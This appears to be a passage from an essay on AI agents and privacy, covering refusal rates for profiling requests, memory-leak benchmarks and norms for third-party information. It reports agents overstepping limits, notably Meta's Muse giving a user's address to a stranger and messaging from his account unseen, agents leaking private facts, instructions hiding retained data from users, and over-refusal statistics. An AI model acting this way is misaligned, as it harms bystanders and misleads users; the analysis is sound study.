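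This approach is reasonable because people with a harmful purpose rarely admit it when asked, so the question mostly inconveniences honest users. Asking also lets everyone learn which answers work. Deciding by stated purpose has the same defect, since the fixated patient can claim to work for a clinic.

However, an agent can also ask about a purpose to find out how much the user needs. If the agent asks, "What do you need to know about her?", the clinic will reply that it wants to check Marta's licence. The agent can check it and provide nothing else. The patient can give the same reply, but he will learn only that Marta is a licensed nurse, which he already knew. Because the purpose limits what the agent provides, lying gains him much less than it would if a good enough purpose entitled him to everything.

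### How models respond in practice

Chen and colleagues asked various AI models to profile 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and recorded how often each model refused. The table shows the results for models they tested in several configurations. "Deep research" means a commercial agent that searches at length and writes a report.

| Model | No web search | Web search | Search and reasoning | Deep research |
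|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3; R1 for reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | Not tested | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Several models often declined to answer when they had no web access, but never declined once they could search. A privacy rule should produce the opposite pattern. GPT-4o got none of its facts right without search, so its answers revealed nothing, but 71% were right with search. Many of the refusals without search may have occurred because the model had no information about the person, which would explain why they disappeared once it could search.

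Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 requests when used as a deep research agent and none when used with ordinary search and reasoning. When Chen and colleagues used it to run IcebergExplorer, it refused once. Refusals can evidently depend more on the product built around a model than on the model itself.

The subjects were academics, who generally want people to find their work, so an answer listing their publications is not a failure. Because the test covered only 30 people, a model that never refused in the test could still have a true refusal rate of almost 10%. The models are also now old. In Harrison Dupré's later test with home addresses, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined requests that Grok answered.

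Chen and colleagues also tested a standing instruction telling the model to refuse privacy-related tasks, a defence that a provider could introduce immediately. They tried it on four models at four stages of IcebergExplorer's work. It blocked 6.9% of attempts in one of the 16 combinations and none in the other 15. Even the 6.9% may be too high, because the researchers counted badly formatted output as a success for the defence.

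Another defence was for people to plant text on their own web pages to confuse the program. It worked at most 0.23% of the time, and Marta couldn't use it because she has no pages of her own.

These results are a good reason not to rely on a standing instruction alone. The researchers didn't test better training or separate monitoring, so the results don't show that either would fail. Still, determined people can often get around a refusal.

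Some users need little effort to identify a person with an AI agent. CyberScoop reports that Lermen and colleagues' agent identified only a minority of the interviewed scientists, but the successful attempts often took just a summary and a request to name the person.

Models may also refuse one part of a request but answer the part that matters. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) tested requests about targeting individuals. When asked about large-scale political profiling, ChatGPT described suitable methods, then said it couldn't provide a script to run. Such a refusal may barely hinder a user who can program, and so may do little to protect the people they want to profile.

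Counting only the harmful requests that a model refuses makes the strictest model look best. *ScrapeBench* (2026), which covers the related area of automated data collection from websites, avoids this by also counting refusals where collection was allowed. Without legal guidance, the human participants included for comparison complied 48.9% of the time on websites that prohibited collection, but also held back 38.9% of the time on websites that didn't. Their caution evidently stopped a lot of permitted work, and a vague privacy rule could easily do the same.

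Reminders about the law raised people's compliance to as much as 65.1%. Claude's compliance rate rose by 85% under the same conditions. The AI agents also checked legal resources, such as terms of service, much more often than people did. The agents checked them on 52% to 83% of the websites that prohibited collection.

Instructions about the law had a large effect, but Chen and colleagues' instruction about privacy had almost none. Differences between the models could fully explain this. However, an agent in the later test could also read a specific rule for the website it was visiting, whereas "refuse privacy-related tasks" leaves the model to work out which tasks those are. If that made the difference, developers should write privacy rules that specify the information and circumstances they cover.

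### Whether refusal achieves anything

If an agent refuses a stalker's request, the stalker can still pay a people-search site, hire an investigator, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Antipov notes that the newer doxxing tools require no investigative skill. If dangerous people can get the information anyway, refusal seems to inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone.

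If this objection is right, the agent's help adds no risk in the threshold calculation. That is nearly true for a man whose address is on sale for a dollar, but not for Marta if no website has connected her sister's photographs with the blog and the rota. Someone would have to connect them, and the alternatives to using the agent are slower, more expensive or less capable.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of how much less capable open-weight models are than commercial ones. They ran IcebergExplorer with both kinds. With Qwen3, an open-weight model, the program produced about 19 facts per person, of which about 15 (78%) were correct. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, it produced 96, of which about 89 were correct. Someone who could use only Qwen3 would therefore have found over 80% fewer correct facts.

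The same results also show the limits of refusal. Qwen3, an open-weight model, got about 15 facts per person right in two minutes, while human experts took 18 minutes to find as many. Even then, it could replace an expert's quick search. Such models have improved since, so refusals by commercial providers probably hinder a determined user less today.

The objection that users can go elsewhere also applies to honest users. If a stalker can easily find an alternative, a landlord can too, and he loses little from the refusal. Suppose that if nobody had an alternative, refusing a certain request would prevent 10 units of harm and make honest users lose 8 units of benefit. If half of each group goes elsewhere, the refusal prevents 5 units of harm and honest users lose 4 units of benefit, so it is still worthwhile. But if 80% of the harmful users go elsewhere and only half of the honest ones do,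 it prevents 2 units of harm and honest users still lose 4 units of benefit. Alternatives therefore weaken the case for refusal mainly when harmful users are more likely than honest ones to go elsewhere.

Some people who seek personal information to cause harm are determined. Liam Youens placed order after order with Docusearch over six weeks, and one refusal would hardly have stopped him. Others are less committed. A man who is angry after an argument might ask an agent for his former girlfriend's new address at midnight but never think of hiring an investigator. Nobody knows how many people like him would give up after a refusal, but each further step they have to take gives them time to calm down.

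Refusals can deter fraud by making it more expensive. If a fraud makes 11 cents per person and refusals push fraudsters to a method that costs 20 cents more per person, the fraud is no longer profitable. This could save the public a lot of money even if every fraudster knew about the alternative.

Refusal can also drive a dangerous user to an open-weight model on his own computer, where no provider would see his messages. If Zhou had switched to one, OpenAI couldn't have reported him. Providers therefore have reason to respond to clear threats with more than a refusal, though supplying an address in the hope of keeping someone under observation would be perverse.

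Publishers could make changes that protect people whichever agent a stranger used. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving out full names where they aren't needed and removing hidden data from files. Seven of the 49 images their program collected still contained such data, which can include where a photograph was taken. Marta's club could list her by her initials, so a search for her full name would no longer lead to her races. Some runners would dislike this, and it would not remove copies that web archives had already saved.

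### The case for legal limits

Paleka and colleagues conclude that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals". Their experiment measured what an agent can find but didn't compare countries with and without such limits, so the conclusion depends on further argument.

The argument is strongest for governments and large companies, because they can afford to build their own agents, as the researchers did. A provider's rules don't bind anyone who doesn't use its models. OpenAI says no one should ever use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, but a government that wants to identify its anonymous critics could use a different model. Critics who know this may stop writing, even if the government never looks for them.

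Voluntary action has also been inconsistent. When Chen and colleagues told social media platforms about AI tools that kept displaying people's deleted information, some never replied. Two asked for details, and only one said it intended to address the problem.

Legal requests were more effective in the same study. The researchers helped volunteers file "Right to Erasure" requests under European data protection law, with evidence of where each fact had come from. Publishers removed the original material, and the copies came down too. The researchers don't report how many requests failed, and few people would have this kind of help. But an agent could prepare such requests for its own user.

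Legal limits would do less to stop a lone stalker or an anonymous forum. Stalking is already a crime in many countries, and people who join harassment campaigns are unlikely to know what data protection law prohibits. The GDPR may also exempt someone who compiles a profile for purely personal use. If lawmakers banned private research into other people, the ban would also cover genealogists and worried tenants, and the police could hardly enforce it without inspecting what people read.

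Lawmakers could do more by regulating organisations that profile people in bulk or sell the results. These organisations have assets to lose and usually keep records that a regulator can inspect. Limiting sales would also cover people-search sites. An agent's refusal would then be more useful, because a stalker would have fewer other places to look. Journalists and human rights investigators would need an exemption based on the work they do, since anyone can claim either title.

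Company rules will still matter where the law applies, because a court can act only after someone complains, and Marta can't complain about a profile she has never heard of. The agent receives the request before the profile exists, so it can prevent the harm by refusing.

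## Information about other people that the user hands over

Users sometimes give an agent information about other people, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. Marta's sister might paste in Marta's text messages and ask how to reply, connect an inbox with ten years of their emails, upload a contact list, or mention Marta in a chat that the agent still remembers months later. The sister is then both the user and the discloser, and Marta still isn't part of the conversation.

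An agent that refused to handle information about other people could hardly help users with their own lives. Users ask about a friend who has stopped replying, a father who shouldn't be driving any more, or a manager who shouts, and they can't describe the problem without describing the other person. Such an agent would be even less useful with an inbox, because other people wrote much of what is in it. *IDP-Bench* mentions a journalist who wanted help with an article and gave a chatbot WhatsApp messages containing other people's information.

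Refusing would also do little to protect Marta, because the agent has to read the message to find out that it is about her. Her sister could ask a close friend for advice about her without betraying her, and asking an agent is mostly similar. The main difference is that the company running the agent usually receives a copy of the message, which is a reason to limit what happens to that copy rather than to withhold the advice.

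### The exception for material the user supplies

OpenAI's Model Spec, which generally forbids models to reveal private facts about people, makes an exception for content that the user has directly provided. The model should agree to limited requests to transform or analyse that content, such as translating, summarising, classifying or reformatting it, even if the result would normally be prohibited. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a spreadsheet with just the names, class years and phone numbers. The model should produce it, and OpenAI marks a refusal as wrong.

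OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the material gains little ability to do harm from a transformed version of it. Many simpler tools can also reformat a file or check its spelling. The added chance of harm, *u* in the harm threshold, is close to zero. OpenAI tells its models to assume that the user has the right to provide the content, because its terms of service forbid violating other people's rights and a model often can't tell whether the user has that right.

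Under this exception, the model should output only material drawn from what the user supplied and shouldn't fill in missing parts. It may not use a link or title from the user to fetch restricted content, and the exception covers "information, not actions".

This reasoning works well for the alumni directory, but having a document is different from knowing what is in it. Suppose an employee has access to a shared inbox with 40,000 emails and asks an agent which of his colleagues seem to be looking for another job. He could have read every email himself but never would have, so the answer would be as new to him as a profile compiled from public pages. OpenAI allows its models to analyse supplied content but limits them to material drawn from it, and it isn't obvious how that limit applies to a conclusion that no email states. An agent would do better to treat a request to infer a named colleague's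 plans or illnesses like a request to search for that information.

The argument that the user already has the information fails when the agent adds web searches, because she then receives facts she didn't have. It also fails when the agent sends the material to somebody else who didn't have it. Storage can cause a problem too, because a saved fact can turn up in a later task, when the user may have forgotten that the agent knows it. This problem is less obvious because the agent saves only what the user has already told it.

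### Four acts and their norms

*IDP-Bench* describes Liu and Biczók's distinction between improper sharing, storage and processing of data about several people. For an agent, it helps to split processing into answering the user's question and combining the information with search results, because the risks are so different.

| What the agent does | Norm |
|---|---|
| Uses the information to answer | Use whatever the user supplied that helps with the question |
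| Stores it | Save only what the user would expect to need again, along with any condition on its use |
| Combines it with searches | Search for the topic, not for the person |
| Passes it on | Tell the recipient only what the task requires, and ask the user before including anything told in confidence |

The norms get stricter down the table because each act takes the information further from the conversation in which the subject first revealed it. A sister who hears something in confidence can usually seek advice about it, but she can't announce it at the subject's workplace.

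### From a question about Marta to an email to her hospital

Marta tells her sister in confidence that she has depression. The sister then writes to her AI agent: "My sister Marta has just found out she has depression, and I'm the only person she's told. How can I support her without smothering her?"

The agent should use everything in the message to answer. For example, it shouldn't suggest rallying the family, because nobody else knows about Marta's diagnosis. It doesn't need Marta's surname, her employer or the name of her medication, so it shouldn't ask for them. If her sister instead asked how to use the diagnosis to frighten Marta into giving up her share of their mother's house, the agent should decline. OpenAI's exception wouldn't change this, because it doesn't override the rules against harmful help.

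A week later, Marta's sister writes, "She cancelled on me again. Should I go round?" An agent that remembers Marta's depression diagnosis can give a better answer. If it saves the diagnosis, it should also save that Marta told her sister in confidence and that her sister wanted advice, because that context could later protect Marta.

Saving nothing is a reasonable alternative, since the sister can explain again in one sentence. Even a small error rate is dangerous when an agent keeps a fact for a long time. If the agent writes 100 messages for the sister over a year, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly revealing the diagnosis, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The errors won't be independent, since most messages will have nothing to do with Marta, but an agent can't reveal a diagnosis it hasn't kept. The agent could ask before saving a fact about someone else's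 health, or delete the fact after a few weeks without use.

**Combining it with searches.** Looking up how to support someone with depression will probably improve the advice and reveals nothing about Marta. Searching for her by name could lead the agent to her former partner's blog. It might learn there that she had been ill before and tell her sister, which Marta had chosen not to do. A query containing her full name and the word "depression" would also disclose both to the search company.

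An agent can make similar connections without the web. Suppose the sister mentions in March that Marta has given up wine, in April that Marta has stopped running, and in May that Marta has a scan at the hospital. The sister has never said that Marta is pregnant, and may not have thought of it, but an agent that remembers all three chats could easily guess. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for hidden privacy risks like this that arise across sessions.

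Six weeks later, Marta has food poisoning and asks her sister to let the ward know. The sister tells the agent, "Email Marta's ward and say she can't work tonight." The agent searches its memory for a reason and writes that Marta can't come in because of her depression.

That email would be false, and it would disclose to Marta's employer a diagnosis she had shared with one person. A nurse might well fear that her manager would question her fitness to work. To cover the shift, the ward staff needed to know only that Marta was unwell and wouldn't be in.

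A reply may reveal that someone has depression even if it leaves out the word. A manager who reads that Marta is "having a difficult time again and adjusting to new tablets" can probably guess. *InferPriv* (2026), which evaluates assistants that answer outsiders on a user's behalf, therefore counts it as a violation when a recipient infers a private fact, even if the reply only implied it. Its recipients draw on the reply and general knowledge without trying to trick the assistant, and the disclosure can't be undone once they have learned the fact.

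Sometimes the employer should know about the diagnosis, which may be the main point of the email if Marta has asked her sister to help her request fewer night shifts. The agent can't tell from its memory which situation it is in, so it should draft the email without the diagnosis, show it to the sister, and ask whether she wants to give a reason.

### Tests of agents with memory and inbox access

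Whether agents follow such norms matters more now that they can remember information from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all support this. The best-known test of how models use this memory is CIMemories, which Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues released in 2025. It gives a model a "memory bank" containing 147 kinds of fact about an invented user, and then a task such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that each fact has a label for each task showing whether sharing it would be appropriate. For instance, sharing medical history in a loan application counts as a violation.

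*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 69%, counted fact by fact, among the leading models at the time. The 69% is the worst result, so a typical model may have done much better, and today's models are newer. The test also gave the model the facts directly, which makes them harder to ignore than facts it has to look up. Even a tenth of that rate would be alarming for an agent that writes several emails a day.

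*Privacy Collapse* found that further training can make the problem worse. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it a little more on selected examples) to make it more helpful. A model trained this way may learn that using its memory is generally helpful, and so mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application, even if nobody trained it to be indiscreet. The agent that told the hospital about Marta's depression would have made a similar mistake by trying to supply a good reason.

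CIMemories concerns the user's own secrets. For information about other people, the closest benchmark is *IDP-Bench*, which tested eight open-weight models on 97 short scenarios involving group photographs, contact lists, shared calendars and similar material. Each scenario included a vague instruction to share something, and the models had to identify whose information it was and judge whether sharing it would be appropriate.

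Six of the eight models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people. Seven scored below 74% at naming the people other than the main subject, and five scored below 77% at judging whether to share. The two largest Qwen models scored 91% to 96% on that judgement, but named the other people correctly only 61% to 73% of the time. An agent needs both abilities to write a discreet email, because even if it detects a problem, it can't choose what to leave out without identifying whose secret is at stake.

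These scores are hard to apply in practice. Sharing was inappropriate in all 97 scenarios, so a model that objected to everything would have received a perfect score for judgement, even though it would be useless as an assistant. The models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, are also several generations old.

*IDP-Bench* only had models answer questions, so it didn't test how they would act. PrivacyLens, an earlier benchmark that supplied its starting material, also had models carry out tasks with tools. *IDP-Bench* reports that these models often acted differently from how they had answered, and that leading ones leaked private information in more than 25% of interactions. A model could therefore explain correctly why Marta's employer shouldn't learn her diagnosis and still put it in the email.

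To avoid rewarding silence, *HEAMS* (November 2026) scores memory systems on both the share of tasks in which they reveal anything they should have withheld and how much of the permitted information reaches the final answer. An email to the ward that left out both the diagnosis and the fact that Marta wasn't coming would do well on the first measure and fail the second. *HEAMS* also tests deletion by asking about a fact before and after a request to erase it.

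Researchers have rarely studied people in Marta's position. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* reviewed 58 studies and counted 123 roles in which someone other than the main user was involved. In 100 of them, the person dealt with the assistant directly, for example by sharing an account or receiving its messages. Only eight involved people whose information had reached the assistant through someone else's data. The count reflects what researchers chose to study and almost certainly understates how common such people are, since anyone who has emailed a person with an AI assistant may be one of them.

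The review also describes evidence that models leak more private information in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one chats. An agent could reveal something private to all of Marta's relatives at once with one careless sentence in a family group chat.

### Muse and the seller's address

In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an agent that can read a user's messages and email and act on their behalf. The Associated Press's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) reports that Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews technology, let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, and that within a day a buyer was standing outside his house late at night.

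*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) recounts how Muse agreed on a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and didn't know about any of it. He and the buyer later made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

The address Muse gave out was Robb's own, but a home address usually belongs to everyone who lives there. If Robb had lived with a partner who had moved to escape somebody, Muse would have revealed her address too, even though she hadn't agreed to let an agent sell anything.

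*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted that Muse might have overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation Robb had already given. Both are plausible, and the second is more worrying for other people. A seller who permits an agent to "arrange the pickup" has arguably allowed it to share an address, since a buyer has to know where to go, but he probably still expects to be told before the buyer sets off. General permission given at the start is therefore a poor substitute for asking him just before sending the address. The incident shows that a popular product could send an address to a stranger without the owner noticing, though one incident can't show how often this happens.

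Muse also stores a great deal about people who have never used it. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's internal instructions and found that every hour it updates pages about the user and the people mentioned in chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages record how the user met someone, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Meta didn't dispute the findings and said Muse remembers what matters to users, including information they choose to share about others.

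The phrase "choose to share" describes a pasted message fairly well. It describes an inbox much less well, because the user chose only once, to connect it, and other people wrote its thousands of messages without knowing that an agent would read them. TIME put the number of users at 4 million. If Muse kept pages on 25 people for each user, it would hold 100 million pages, although many people would appear in several users' collections.

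According to Meta, each user's files stay on a separate virtual machine, and neither its advertising system nor other users' agents can read them. This protection is important because a hundred separate pages about Marta, each visible to one friend's agent, are much less dangerous than one page that anyone can query. But separation doesn't stop her sister's agent from using information from its own page in an email to the hospital.

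A user can tell Muse to forget something, but the message that first contained it may remain in the chat. TIME found instructions telling the agent not to point this out. The sister could then believe she had erased Marta's diagnosis when she hadn't, and Marta can't ask Muse to forget it herself. OpenAI's agents, called dots, have a similar limitation. Sataua reports that switching off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received.

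### Whether an agent should mention that a secret is someone else's

People often reveal information about others without noticing, and Franz and Benlian's experiment suggested that a small prompt can make them much less likely to do it. An agent is well placed to give one because it can recognise a diagnosis or a phone number in the text and, unlike a fixed warning on a screen, can take into account what the user is about to do.

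When the sister asks for advice, however, she has already shared the information, so a warning comes too late to prevent anything. A reply that began by reminding her that health information is sensitive would make her feel accused for trying to help, and might stop her from asking again. The harm is greater for a woman who describes her partner's violence and gets a remark about his privacy.

A prompt is useful when the user can still change what happens, which usually means just before the agent saves, uploads or sends something. For example, the agent could ask, "This draft mentions Marta's depression. Shall I leave it out?", which the user can answer quickly. Before the user grants access to a contact list, the agent could say that it needs only one number and doesn't have to read the other 400. That may be the most useful prompt, because few people who tap "Allow" think they are disclosing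 anything.

OpenAI's *Privacy hackathon report* (2026) describes "Ghost", a tool along these lines that participants proposed at an OpenAI privacy event in Dublin. Ghost would check text just before a person posted it, explain what a reader could infer, and offer to post it anyway, edit it or drop it. It would also learn who tends to overshare and adjust the strength of its warnings. The proposal is not OpenAI policy, and the report gives no test results. Ghost's designers were mainly thinking of people who reveal too much about themselves, but the same check could cover a post that reveals a sister's diagnosis.

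A reminder becomes preachy when it tells users something they already know, judges them, or repeats itself after they have decided. OpenAI's Model Spec has two examples that apply here, though neither is about privacy. A user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get the plan without an opening lecture on ethics. If a user on a video call steps away from a pan of food, the model should stay quiet until there is smoke. Similarly, an agent that knows a secret should raise the issue only when a draft would reveal it to someone who shouldn't learn it.

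How often an agent comments matters as much as its tone. If the sister mentions other people in 30 messages a week and only one leads to an email that would reveal a secret, an agent that commented on all 30 would interrupt her needlessly 29 times. She would soon stop reading the comments, including the one that mattered. Another proposal in OpenAI's report would let users set permissions for an agent in advance, each tied to a purpose. The sister could then say once that the agent may use what she tells it about her family's health only for advice.

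An agent that doesn't comment when users share others' secrets in the first conversation may teach them that sharing such secrets with a company is normal. A provider could address this by explaining during setup what the agent keeps about other people. That would reach every user once, without interrupting anyone in the middle of a crisis.

If Marta's sister says, when asked, that Marta wants the ward to know about her depression, the agent should generally believe her and send the email. It can't check, and sisters do speak for each other. The agent should respond differently if the sister has spent the evening complaining about Marta and now wants Marta's manager to hear about the depression. The sister could write that email herself, so declining won't necessarily protect Marta, but the agent has no obligation to send it for her.
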